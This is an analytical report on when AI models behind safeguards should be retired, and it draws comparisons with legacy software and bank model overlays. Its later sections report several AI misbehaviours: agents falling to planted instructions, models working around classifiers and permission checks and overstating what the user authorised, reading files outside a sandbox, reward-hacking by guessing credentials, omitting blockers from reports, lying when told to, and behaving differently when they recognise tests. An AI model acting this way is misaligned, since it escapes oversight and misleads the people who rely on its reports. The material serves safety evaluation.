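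Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and chose 40 cases in which critics had called for an organisation to abandon an algorithm. In 24 of them at least one organisation had done so, and the other 16 systems were still in use. The researchers built a timeline for each case from public documents and identified six common stages, which often overlapped or repeated: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

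In the fifth stage, many owners tried to repair the system before abandoning it, as Amazon did. Others repaired the system and kept it. The health software company Epic overhauled a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after outside tests found serious flaws. Epic changed the model itself, using different inputs and predicting a different outcome. Jordan changed a cash programme for poor families so that the algorithm determined only who was eligible and no longer how much they received. Critics still thought that the programme excluded people in need.

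Johnson and colleagues don't compare technical wrappers with retraining, so their results can't show which kind of repair delays abandonment longer. They do mention a human equivalent of a wrapper, in which social workers who use algorithms to screen reports of child abuse can override a bad score. This reduces the harm but keeps the algorithm in use. An agency that saw only the final decisions might then think its algorithm was better than it was.

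The study also found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes relied on. An American eating disorders charity shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful dieting advice. Arkansas took about three years to abandon an algorithm that cut disabled people's care hours, and officials then had to rush to find another way to allocate care.

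This supports the idea that the cost of replacement, $C$, affects how long a faulty system lasts, but the pattern comes from only 40 selected cases. Johnson and colleagues favoured cases with plenty of public documents and stopped adding them when new ones no longer suggested new themes. This method is reasonable for discovering what can happen, but it can't establish how often. They also suspect that companies had unpublished reasons for some decisions, such as pressure from shareholders.

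### The cases that never become public

The 24 abandoned systems make up 60% of Johnson and colleagues' collection, but this doesn't mean that organisations abandon 60% of faulty algorithms. Journalists rarely report on successful patches or models that developers retire quietly, so failed patches and embarrassing withdrawals are much more likely to enter an incident database.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that developers find faults in 1,000 systems and respond as follows:

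| Response | Systems | Chance of becoming a public case | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Patch that fails | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 30% | 30 |

A researcher who collected all the public cases would find 48 patches, 40 of which (83%) had failed. Among all 900 patches, including those never made public, 100 (11%) had failed. The researcher would also find that developers had withdrawn 38% of faulty systems, when the true share was 10%.

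Public cases can also make patches look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 200 of the 800 patches that seem to work have stopped only the visible harm, while hidden harm continues. A third of all patches would then be inadequate, but most of the additional failures would never become public cases. These are the patches that could keep a model in service too long. Public cases may therefore overstate how often patches fail visibly and understate how often they fail unnoticed.

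The public record of these patches quickly becomes less detailed. For example, several news sites reported the exact number of turns in Bing Chat's first limit and in the early increases. Once the strange replies were no longer news, people had little reason to record when Microsoft dropped the limit or whether it had repaired the model first.

Redden and colleagues' collection is also limited to systems that public bodies cancelled or paused. Critical reporting contributed to 24 of the 61 cancellations, but reporters may have criticised an equal share of the systems that survived. Researchers would need to compare the two groups to learn whether the criticism made a difference. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of the automated systems they use. Researchers could use these registers to choose a sample of systems before knowing which ones would end in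 scandal.

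## What does research on ageing software say about patching and replacement?

Ordinary business software has a much longer history of patching than AI does, and researchers have studied it through surveys and code archives, which depend less on scandals than incident databases do. Their work supports part of the worry about wrappers, since it shows that organisations keep obsolete systems for years, partly because they fear a replacement will fail. There is less evidence that patches cause the delay, and some patches have helped organisations move off an old system safely.

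A legacy system is old software that an organisation still depends on but finds hard to change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise and scored the 69 they named. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) describes the 11 with the worst scores. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and their median age of 41 was about 30 times the median service life of an AI snapshot. Age counted in the scoring, so the 11 are not typical of federal systems.

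Seven of the 11 systems had known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency's system used hardware that the manufacturers no longer supported, and the agency could not remove some weaknesses without modernising the system. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten critical systems that GAO had identified in 2019. Siefken and Fadel (November 2026) reported in *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* that the government was still spending billions to keep old technology running.

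Weak oversight probably explains some of the delay, and GAO does not blame wrappers for it. For nearly a decade, GAO has recommended that the White House budget office tell agencies to identify the systems they need to modernise, but the office has not done so. Only three of the 11 systems had a complete modernisation plan, which includes milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system.

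### Wrapping old code

Engineers were wrapping software they did not fully understand long before language models existed. In *A Survey of Legacy System Modernization Approaches*, Comella-Dorda, Wallnau and colleagues (2000) compared a large organisation's information systems to a brain, "a complex, poorly understood mass" on which everything else depends. They described two ways to modernise such a system without replacing it. In white-box modernisation, engineers work out what the old code does and then restructure it, which is slow and risky. In black-box modernisation, they study only the system's inputs and outputs, and usually build a wrapper around it.

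One common wrapping technique, screen scraping, puts a modern interface on a program designed for text terminals. When a clerk clicks a button on a web page, the wrapper sends the matching command to the old program. It then reads the text that comes back and displays it as a web page. The old program receives the same input it would get from a person at a keyboard, so nobody has to change it.

The system now looks modern to the clerk, but it is as inflexible and hard for the engineers to maintain as before. Critics called this "whipped cream on road kill". Comella-Dorda and colleagues thought this approach could still work well for a stable system that mainly needed to be easier to use. They also warned that engineers often have to understand some of the old system's internals, which they had planned to ignore, before the wrapper will work properly.

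Replacement had serious risks too. Engineers had to build the new system more or less from scratch, while those who might have helped were busy maintaining the old one. The new system could easily be worse for a while, because years of use had exposed many of the old system's bugs, and the old code contained business knowledge that the organisation might not have recorded anywhere else.

Unlike a safety wrapper, screen scraping doesn't stop the old program from producing a wrong tax bill. But both let an organisation keep using a system without understanding how it works inside.

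Wrapping can also be a step towards replacement. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes methods that keep old and new software running together, because the old code contains essential business rules and an organisation can't replace it abruptly. In one method, engineers connect the old rules to a new layer of software and then replace the old code in stages. An AI developer could do something similar with a router that sends some requests, such as medical questions, to the successor first and others later.

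### How managers decide

Managers balance how much they spend on maintaining a system against how long it is likely to last. *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort* (Swanson and Dans, 2000) supports this with data on 758 systems in 54 organisations, analysed using a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates several related effects together.

Suppose a repair takes 30 days of work and saves two days of work a month. The repair is worth doing only if the system will stay in use for more than 15 months. A manager who expects to keep a system will therefore approve repairs that a manager about to retire it would refuse.

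This makes any link between wrappers and long service harder to interpret. If AI developers behave like these managers, they will build the best wrappers for the models they already intend to keep. Heavily wrapped models would then stay in service longer even if the wrappers didn't affect the decision to retire them.

Swanson and Dans also found that managers expected larger systems to last longer, although earlier advice had suggested the opposite. One plausible reason is that larger systems are harder to modernise. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) reports that the usual modernisation methods work well for smaller systems but often require too much manual work to be practical for very large ones.

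Estimates of how long software will last may be too short. *Evolvable Systems* (Agarwal and Tiwana, 2015) reports that many systems outlast their intended lives by decades. One example is a US air traffic control system from the 1970s that was still in use after repeated attempts to replace it.

Past spending on a system seems to have little direct effect on whether it is replaced. A survey of senior technology managers in the US and Canada found that they were more inclined to replace a system if it lacked capabilities, was hard to get support for, or had few technical connections to other systems. Large past investments did not significantly weaken that inclination, although theory and earlier interviews had suggested they would. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a company keeps a system because it has already spent so much on patching it.

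Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, found a less direct effect in a survey of 112 senior managers. Those who saw more risk in replacing a system were less inclined to replace it. Investment and complexity were both linked to higher replacement risk, so past spending may still discourage replacement by making it seem riskier. Both surveys measured intentions, which managers may not act on.

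Fear of replacement can be reasonable. To include it in the earlier test for replacement, let $p$ be the probability that the project fails and the old system stays, and let $D$ be the monthly saving in harm and running costs. As before, $n$ is the number of months of service and $C$ the one-off cost. If the organisation pays $C$ either way, the project is worth starting when

$$(1-p) \times D \times n > C.$$

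Suppose a replacement would cost 240 units and save 10 units a month for 60 months. The project is worth starting if its chance of failure is below 60%. If a wrapper halves the monthly saving by making the old system less harmful, the chance of failure has to be below 20%. So even when replacement is still worthwhile, a wrapper can lead managers who overestimate the risk of failure to keep the old system.

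### Four companies that left MS-DOS

*Intensifying to cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) reconstructs what happened at four companies that sold office software after they decided to give up an old system. Surveys of intentions reveal little about this process. All four companies had built their products on MS-DOS, Microsoft's old text-based operating system, and moved to Windows from the 1990s onwards. The researchers conducted 49 interviews, read company documents and gave the companies invented names.

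| Company | Approximate number of clients | Did its products depend on one another? | Time taken to leave MS-DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | 10 | No | 3 years |
| MedCo | 100 | No | 8 years |
| LargStrict | 1,000 | Yes | 11 years |
| LargLenient | 900 | Yes | More than 13 years |

The change was fairly simple at SmallCo because the company had few clients and a single product, but the technical staff still needed more than a year to persuade the financial officer that demand for the old product would not last. The product worked and clients were still asking for it, so the sales figures showed no sign of a problem.

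MedCo's young developers wanted to drop MS-DOS before the Windows product was ready. The company's managers spent three years defending and improving the old product, partly because clients wanted it to have features promised with Windows. During one sales demonstration, a senior engineer began to criticise MS-DOS to the client, and the marketing manager trod on his toes under the table to stop him.

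Mehrizi and colleagues concluded that abandoning an old system can require strengthening it for a while. MedCo would have broken its promise to support its clients if it had dropped the old product too early. Likewise, a wrapper that makes a faulty model safer while its successor is being prepared can be a necessary part of replacing that model.

Some of the companies' experiences support the worry, though. LargLenient's engineers became so good at extending MS-DOS that by the time Windows arrived, they had built almost all its new features into their own products. The research manager feared that the company would be buried with the old technology "because we were too capable in developing MS-DOS". Each improvement to an old product could also make replacing it more work, since clients would expect the same function in the new one. LargStrict resisted many major requests in the two years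 before its new products came out, partly to limit this extra work.

LargStrict and LargLenient also had to build gateways, programs that carried data from the old products to the new ones. LargLenient had many experienced engineers working on them for several years. It realised that clients might use the gateways to keep the old system in use, so it set dates for removing them and made most of them carry data only from the old system to the new one, not back.

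LargStrict set its clients a strict deadline and had enough bargaining power to enforce it. LargLenient let its clients take their time and took longer to finish the move away from MS-DOS. This fits the idea that firm deadlines speed up retirement, but two companies are far too few to prove it. All four companies in the study eventually left MS-DOS, so the study can't show how often a company strengthens an old system and then never leaves it.

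*Stuck in the Middle* (Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2025) studies an organisation that introduced a new business-intelligence system, which turns company data into reports, but failed to withdraw the old one. The organisation's lack of control over systems from outside suppliers contributed to this failure.

A case study describes a manufacturing site that struggled to replace its most important systems while its parent company was introducing a standard commercial package. Incomplete replacement can leave hidden dependencies between old and new software, a form of technical debt, which is the extra work that a quick solution creates for later. This debt makes the old system harder to withdraw and can gradually leave an organisation with few other options. The damage in this case came from an unfinished replacement, so starting to replace a system doesn't guarantee that an organisation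 will be able to stop using it.

### Why repairs don't keep software young

Software tends to deteriorate as people change it, even if each change is sensible. A quick fix in one place relies on code in another, and after a few thousand fixes nobody can safely change either. *Atrophy in Aging Systems* (2024) measured this over 25 years in 1,354 systems, covering 190 million lines of code and 19 million changes. As the systems deteriorated, they gained new functions more slowly and had more bugs, and developers lost interest in working on them. Organisations also found it harder to introduce new systems alongside them.

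The usual remedy is to make the code more modular by dividing it into parts that engineers can change separately. Small improvements of this kind slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and they worked less well as a system got older. The study therefore recommends that organisations plan to phase systems out instead of maintaining them for ever.

This is the best evidence in this literature against relying on repairs indefinitely, because it comes from the code itself rather than from managers' opinions. The engineers were improving the program's structure, which is a more thorough repair than wrapping, so a wrapper that leaves the old code alone is unlikely to prevent decay any better. But the finding is about how software ages, and it doesn't show that repairs led organisations to postpone replacement.

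### How well the comparison fits AI models

Model weights don't deteriorate in this way, because a snapshot's weights stay the same throughout its service. The main reason old software becomes dangerous to change therefore doesn't apply to them.

But a fixed model can still become less suitable as the world changes. Holvitie and Leppänen (2016), in *On the Interplay of Technical Debt and Legacy*, argued that unchanged software can accumulate technical debt because its surroundings no longer match the assumptions built into it. A model might keep recommending a drug that doctors have stopped prescribing, or a jailbreak that nobody knew about at launch might spread online. A developer can deal with some of these problems through the wrapper, for instance by giving the model up-to-date drug information.

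*Atrophy in Aging Systems* is more relevant to the wrapper than to the model's weights, because the wrapper is much more like ordinary software. People keep adding instructions to system prompts, exceptions to filters and rules to routers, and a wrapper that works with different models may outlast several of them. A developer could retire every model on time and still depend on ten-year-old safeguards that everyone is afraid to change.

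Replacement is also much easier for an AI developer than for a federal agency. The agency has to commission a new system and may get nothing for its money. Large AI developers are usually training a successor anyway, so they have already paid for most of the replacement by the time they consider retiring a model. If the new model disappoints users, the developer can restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

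In the earlier example, suppose that 180 of the 240 units were development costs that the developer has already paid. Only 60 remain to be spent, so replacement is worth trying if its chance of failure is below 90%. If a wrapper halves the monthly saving, that limit falls only to 80%. A wrapper is more likely to change the decision when the model has a short service life left. With 16 months left instead of 60, replacement is worth trying if the chance of failure is below 62.5% for an unwrapped model, but only if it is below 25% for a wrapped one.

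The developer of a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, can also switch it off for everyone. LargStrict needed bargaining power to make its clients leave, and LargLenient was still helping some clients after its formal obligation to support them had ended. Mehrizi and colleagues expected hosted software to create different tensions, because many customers share one system and one party's decision immediately affects the others. This fits hosted AI models well. A few customers who refuse to move are unlikely to keep a hosted model in service for 40 years, but shutting it down can break the applications of customers who aren't ready.

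Hidden dependence on an AI model may be harder to find than hidden dependence on old software. A patient engineer can read old code and discover that the payroll program relies on a particular date format. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a customer's software may rely on an undocumented pattern in the model's output, such as putting the day before the month. The customer might discover this only when a successor model puts the month first. Safeguards fitted to one model's errors, like the correction cascades described earlier, add to this hidden dependence.

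Customers can also carry the old system's problems into the new one. Alexandrova, Rapanotti and Horrocks found that government organisations tend to treat an old system's features as requirements for its replacement, and then reproduce ways of working that existed only because of the old system's limitations. An AI customer could do the same by judging a successor on how closely its answers match the old model's. If the old model was overconfident about drug doses, a more careful successor would fail some of those comparisons by giving better answers.

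AI developers probably fear replacing their systems too, although nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. The protests over GPT-4o would give any company reason to be nervous about withdrawing a popular model. The survey of US and Canadian managers found that they were keener to replace a system when it lacked capabilities. This suggests that developers also feel pressure to replace AI models, which quickly fall behind their rivals. But a model can be unsafe without being outdated, and its developer may then feel little pressure to replace it until a more capable rival appears.

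The comparison with old software is closest for organisations that run models themselves. A hospital might, for example, have built an open-weight model into its patient records system, with filters written by a contractor who has since left. The model's developer cannot switch it off, and every connection to the records makes replacing it look riskier. The filters would also give managers a defensible reason to delay the replacement for another year. Such a model could easily stay in use much longer than the 16 months typical of hosted models.

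## Is a newer model safer than an old one behind safeguards?

A newer model is often safer, but only if it has good safeguards of its own. In Anthropic's tests, an older model with its wrapper regularly did better than a newer model without one. Retraining seems to matter most for faults that wrappers handle badly, such as faults in the actions of AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own). Most of the evidence comes from developers testing their own products, and newer models are more likely to recognise that they are being tested.

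### What wrappers correct well

Wrappers work best on content a classifier can recognise in a single message. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored as high as the test could measure when Anthropic tested them on examples of harmful cybersecurity requests. A contractor, 10a Labs, sent the model over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. The classifier test covers types of misuse Anthropic had already defined, so it is less informative about types the company hadn't thought of.

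System prompts also help in long conversations, perhaps because they influence every reply. Anthropic tests long conversations by having another Claude model play a user with a written persona and set of tactics, then grading the whole conversation. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but it handled only 60% of the long conversations appropriately. With the claude.ai system prompt, it handled 94% of them appropriately.

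The table shows how often Fable 5, from June 2026, and Fable 5.1, from September, responded safely or resisted an attack. In the first three rows, the wrapper is the claude.ai system prompt. In the last row, it is a monitor that looks for planted instructions in what a coding agent reads.

| Test | Fable 5 without wrapper | Fable 5 with wrapper | Fable 5.1 without wrapper | Fable 5.1 with wrapper |
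|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful messages | 96.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 58% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations about child safety | 88% | 98% | 84% | 100% |
| Attacks on coding agents | 13% | 66% | 43% | 87% |

In every row, the wrapped older model beats the unwrapped newer one. When both have wrappers, the newer model is clearly better only at resisting attacks on coding agents. The other differences are small, and the self-harm scores have wide margins of error.

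A customer who compared models without their wrappers could therefore choose the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, resisted 81% of the coding attacks without the monitor, almost twice as many as Fable 5.1. With the monitor, Fable 5.1 resisted slightly more than Sonnet 5, 87% compared with 84%.

These wrappers cause few wrongful refusals but can make a model less useful. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when it had no system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai, compared with 0.01% and 0.59% for Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

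The classifiers also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, by about five points, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). The blogger takes the figure from Anthropic's results and notes that the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

A new model may cost less to run, which can offset some of this. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on several programming tests at about half the cost per task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price 20% below Fable 5's launch price.

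### What wrappers correct badly

A system prompt written to fix a particular fault doesn't always fully fix it. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping with difficult emotions, though always in replies that also discouraged it. The company added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt, but this only partly corrected the problem. Software developers who buy access to the model directly don't get that prompt, so Anthropic encourages them to add similar safeguards.

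Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. A filter that judges each message separately is poorly suited to catch this, because each step may be small and look harmless. The simulated conversations may understate the problem, since some people talk to a chatbot for months.

A fault that nobody has identified is even harder to guard against, because nobody can write an instruction or train a classifier to stop it. In 2024, Dong and colleagues gave the example of a biased answer phrased as a seemingly harmless joke, which existing guardrails might not catch. They also noted that guardrails seldom came with any guarantee of how well they would work. Classifiers have improved a lot since then.

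An agent's action can be right or wrong depending on what the user has allowed. A classifier given only the command to delete a folder can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one that would destroy a year's work. It could also use the agent's account of its instructions, but when the 5.1 model worked around classifiers and permission checks inside Anthropic, the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

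Wrappers are better at protecting agents from outsiders. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in 110 environments containing planted instructions. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks succeeded, and with the strongest safeguards none did. But the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better.

Monitors could in principle catch faults that nobody has named, by looking for signs of deception or bad intent instead of particular content. Anthropic's interpretability team is building monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs some in production. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) said these monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

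Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may work less well on newer models. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An older model may therefore be easier to supervise.

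### When the safeguard is an older model

A wrapper can keep an older model in service. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This makes sense as protection against misuse because Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking, but it is also easier to trick.

The security company Gray Swan tested this with an automated attacker that planted instructions in the material a coding agent was reading. The classifiers mistook much of this material for a cybersecurity request, so Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the harder version of the test instead of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, and none was on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

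The classifiers decided which model answered, so the two sets of requests may have differed in difficulty. The test also triggered the router far more often than ordinary use does. Still, it's hard to attribute the whole gap to easier requests. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The same router slightly worsened the product's score in Anthropic's broader tests of misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The older models answered some requests that the 5.1 model would have refused. They may have been less able to give dangerous help, so a worse score for refusals doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

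### What changing the model achieved

The clearest figures on retraining come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and trained GPT-5 to follow them. It estimated that ChatGPT's replies in real use then fell short of the guides 65% less often than those of the August 15 version, both in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions and in those about suicide and self-harm. The reduction was about 80% for conversations involving emotional reliance on the chatbot.

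OpenAI published this on October 27, so the improvement took less than two and a half months. That weakens the argument that retraining is too slow to be a practical response to a fault.

The suicide figure combines the new model with extra safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the same time, so retraining explains only part of the improvement. OpenAI also wrote the standard and did the measuring. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, which is a better guide to the model's own effect. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on severe mental illness, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. The experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and the ratings don't measure whether users were better off.

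The comparison helps in judging the router OpenAI put around GPT-4o, which sends sensitive messages to GPT-5. Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 undesired responses in a set of difficult conversations about self-harm. The October version of GPT-5 would give 52% fewer, or 48. If the router sent a random 80% of those messages to GPT-5, GPT-4o with the router would give about 58 undesired responses, a fifth more than GPT-5 alone. Even a perfect router could only match GPT-5 on sensitive messages, because GPT-5 would be answering all of them.

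But a better model may not have been available when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the earlier GPT-5 followed the guides in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so 27% is much worse than users would normally have seen. Still, the experts compared GPT-4o only with the October version, so their results don't show whether the August version was any safer for people in distress. On this measure, GPT-4o might not have been overdue for replacement until October.

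Agents have also behaved much better after retraining. Anthropic tests whether its models will use files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that the company deliberately weakens. Mythos 5, from June, did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, from November (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026).

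That would be hard to achieve with a wrapper, because using a password is normal for an agent that has permission. However, the figures can't show which change in training was responsible, or whether the models behave as well outside the test.

Sometimes a developer finds the cause of a fault too late to fix the current model fully. While training the 5.1 model, Anthropic discovered that some exercises were accidentally rewarding it for guessing credentials, and that related cheating had spread to other exercises. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. Users would get the full benefit of that repair only from a later model, and until then the company would have to rely on further training or wrappers.

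### Newer models that are no safer

New models don't improve on everything. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

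OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. So the newer model needed a wrapper to reduce a fault that was less common in the older one, GPT-6 Astra. That alone wouldn't justify keeping GPT-6 Astra in service, but a customer who used the newer model without Codex might well find it less reliable at reporting problems.

Anthropic's September release, the 5.1 model, was similarly uneven. It did better than Mythos 5 in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, but slightly worse than the earlier Opus 5. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed a system prompt's instruction to say something false when the lie seemed fairly harmless.

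Further training can also make a model worse, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did to GPT-4o. Comparing two models on the fault that matters to the customer is therefore more useful than comparing their release dates. A hospital, for example, should care more about how the models handle drug doses than about their average scores across dozens of tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Successive models are harder to compare when they can tell they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If models behave better in tests than they would with real users, a newer one might score better without being safer.

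Anthropic looks for this awareness in the model's internal activity as well as its words. It counts the conversations in which the model seems to treat the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such conversations made up 43% of the total for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

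A simple calculation shows how much this could matter for the sandbox results. Suppose that awareness always prevents bad behaviour and that the model behaves as it would in real use whenever it is unaware. If it is aware in a fraction $a$ of tests, and its true rate of bad behaviour is $b$, then the test will find a rate of

$$(1-a) \times b.$$

If $a$ were 43%, the 3.1% measured for Mythos 5.2 would imply a true rate of 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. To hide a true rate of 39%, awareness would have to prevent the behaviour in 92% of tests. That isn't impossible. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. But a model can consider that possibility without changing what it does.

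Comparing two models also gives some reassurance. Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested more often than Opus 5.5, yet the two had almost the same rate of bad behaviour in the sandbox. If awareness were the main reason for the low rates, Mythos 5.2 would probably have behaved noticeably better. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models and Anthropic measured awareness in a different set of tests.

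Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may take a harmful action because it thinks nobody will be hurt. A developer who doesn't know which effect is larger can't simply adjust the new model's score downwards.

Figures from real use mostly avoid this problem, so OpenAI's 65 to 80% reductions are more convincing than its automated test scores, even though rare conversations are hard to count.

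### The case for a familiar model

A developer that has run a model for a year knows many of its faults and has had time to adjust the wrapper to handle them. Customers know which tasks to check by hand. Much of this work has to be repeated for a new model.

A new model may also be able to do more damage when it goes wrong, so each failure of its safeguards could be more serious even if the model misbehaves less often. In Anthropic's test with known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a fully working attack in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5.

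Uncertainty can make it right to keep the old model even when the new one is probably safer. In a hypothetical example, an old model behind safeguards does 20 units of harm a month. The new model has a 90% chance of doing 10 units a month and a 10% chance of doing 200 because of an undiscovered fault. Its expected harm is 29 units a month, so a developer who had to choose immediately should keep the old model.

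The developer can usually run a trial first, though. Suppose it gives the new model to 5% of users for a month, which is enough to reveal whether the model has the serious fault. Expected harm during the trial is 20.45 units, barely more than before. The developer then switches if the new model is sound and otherwise keeps the old one, which reduces expected harm to 11 units a month. In this example, familiarity with the old model justifies delaying the switch by only a month. That depends on the trial finding any such fault, and a month might be too short to detect something like emotional dependence.

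Familiarity with the old model is also less of an advantage if developers know it less well than they think. An outside partner testing the 5.1 model caught it using a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The partner then investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Fable 5 had been on general sale for much of the summer, and the partner discovered the fault only because it was testing the model's successor.

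Even a fault that developers have described may do more harm than they expect. At launch, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. On August 4, 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

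In all these cases the testers had deliberately switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, but knowing what kind of mistake the models might make didn't prevent the incidents.

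Knowing about a fault is most useful when it shows the developer what to block, as it did with Google's photo label. It was less useful with GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is hard to detect from a user's messages. Having seen a fault many times gives the developer little protection if the wrapper can't recognise it.

Developers often build a successor with similar data and methods, so experience with the old model provides some evidence about the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this when it argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also warns that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that awareness of tests might be more common than the company believes. Familiarity therefore favors the old model most when the successor is much more capable or comes from a different developer,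 and least when the successor is a modest update.

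## How do other industries stop temporary safeguards from becoming permanent?

The strictest rules set a point at which a temporary safeguard is no longer enough, and someone outside the company decides whether it can stay longer. Airlines have had such a rule since 2011, and US government agencies have had one for old network equipment since February 2026. Bank supervisors leave more of the decision to the banks, whose staff still correct many weak models by hand.

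### Bank models that staff correct by hand

Banks have to set money aside for expected loan losses, and they use statistical models to estimate how much. Suppose a model built on years of low interest rates predicts losses of £12 million. Staff think higher rates will push more borrowers into default, so they add £4 million and the bank sets aside £16 million. Bankers call the extra £4 million an overlay, or a post-model adjustment. Nobody has changed the model, so it will probably underestimate losses again next quarter.

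Using an overlay, an adjustment made outside the model, is often the right choice. The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed how 51 large euro-area banks provided for new risks such as energy shortages. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) describes overlays as the best solution when there is too little data to model a risk properly, because forcing the risk into the model would make the model worse.

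At the end of 2023, overlays still made up about a quarter of the provisions against performing loans (roughly, those that borrowers are repaying), with no visible downward trend. They had become common during the pandemic, and many people had expected them to shrink as data came in. New risks kept arriving, though, and the ECB had been pressing banks to provide for them, so the overlays weren't simply left over from the pandemic.

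There is better evidence that banks kept old models too long. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reported in a 2024 letter that even relatively advanced banks were still using "aged models with known limitations" (*Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk*).

Overlays also give managers discretion over provisions, which they may not want to lose. A bank can use that discretion to smooth its profits by setting aside more in good years and less in bad ones. The ECB found that banks with higher profits before provisions tended to have larger overlays, but their models' provisions showed no such link. Riskier lending earns more interest and needs larger provisions, so it might explain some of this, but it should have raised the models' provisions too.

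An overlay can also correct a bank's total provisions while leaving individual loans in the wrong risk category. When a loan becomes significantly riskier, accounting rules require the bank to move it to a riskier category and provide for losses over its whole life instead of just the next 12 months. Many banks increased provisions for a new risk without moving any of the loans it threatened. Only 49% said their adjustments had even a partial effect on these categories, up from 43% a year earlier. Banks whose adjustments had no effect on the categories held smaller provisions relative to their loans.

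### What bank supervisors ask for

The UK's rules are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

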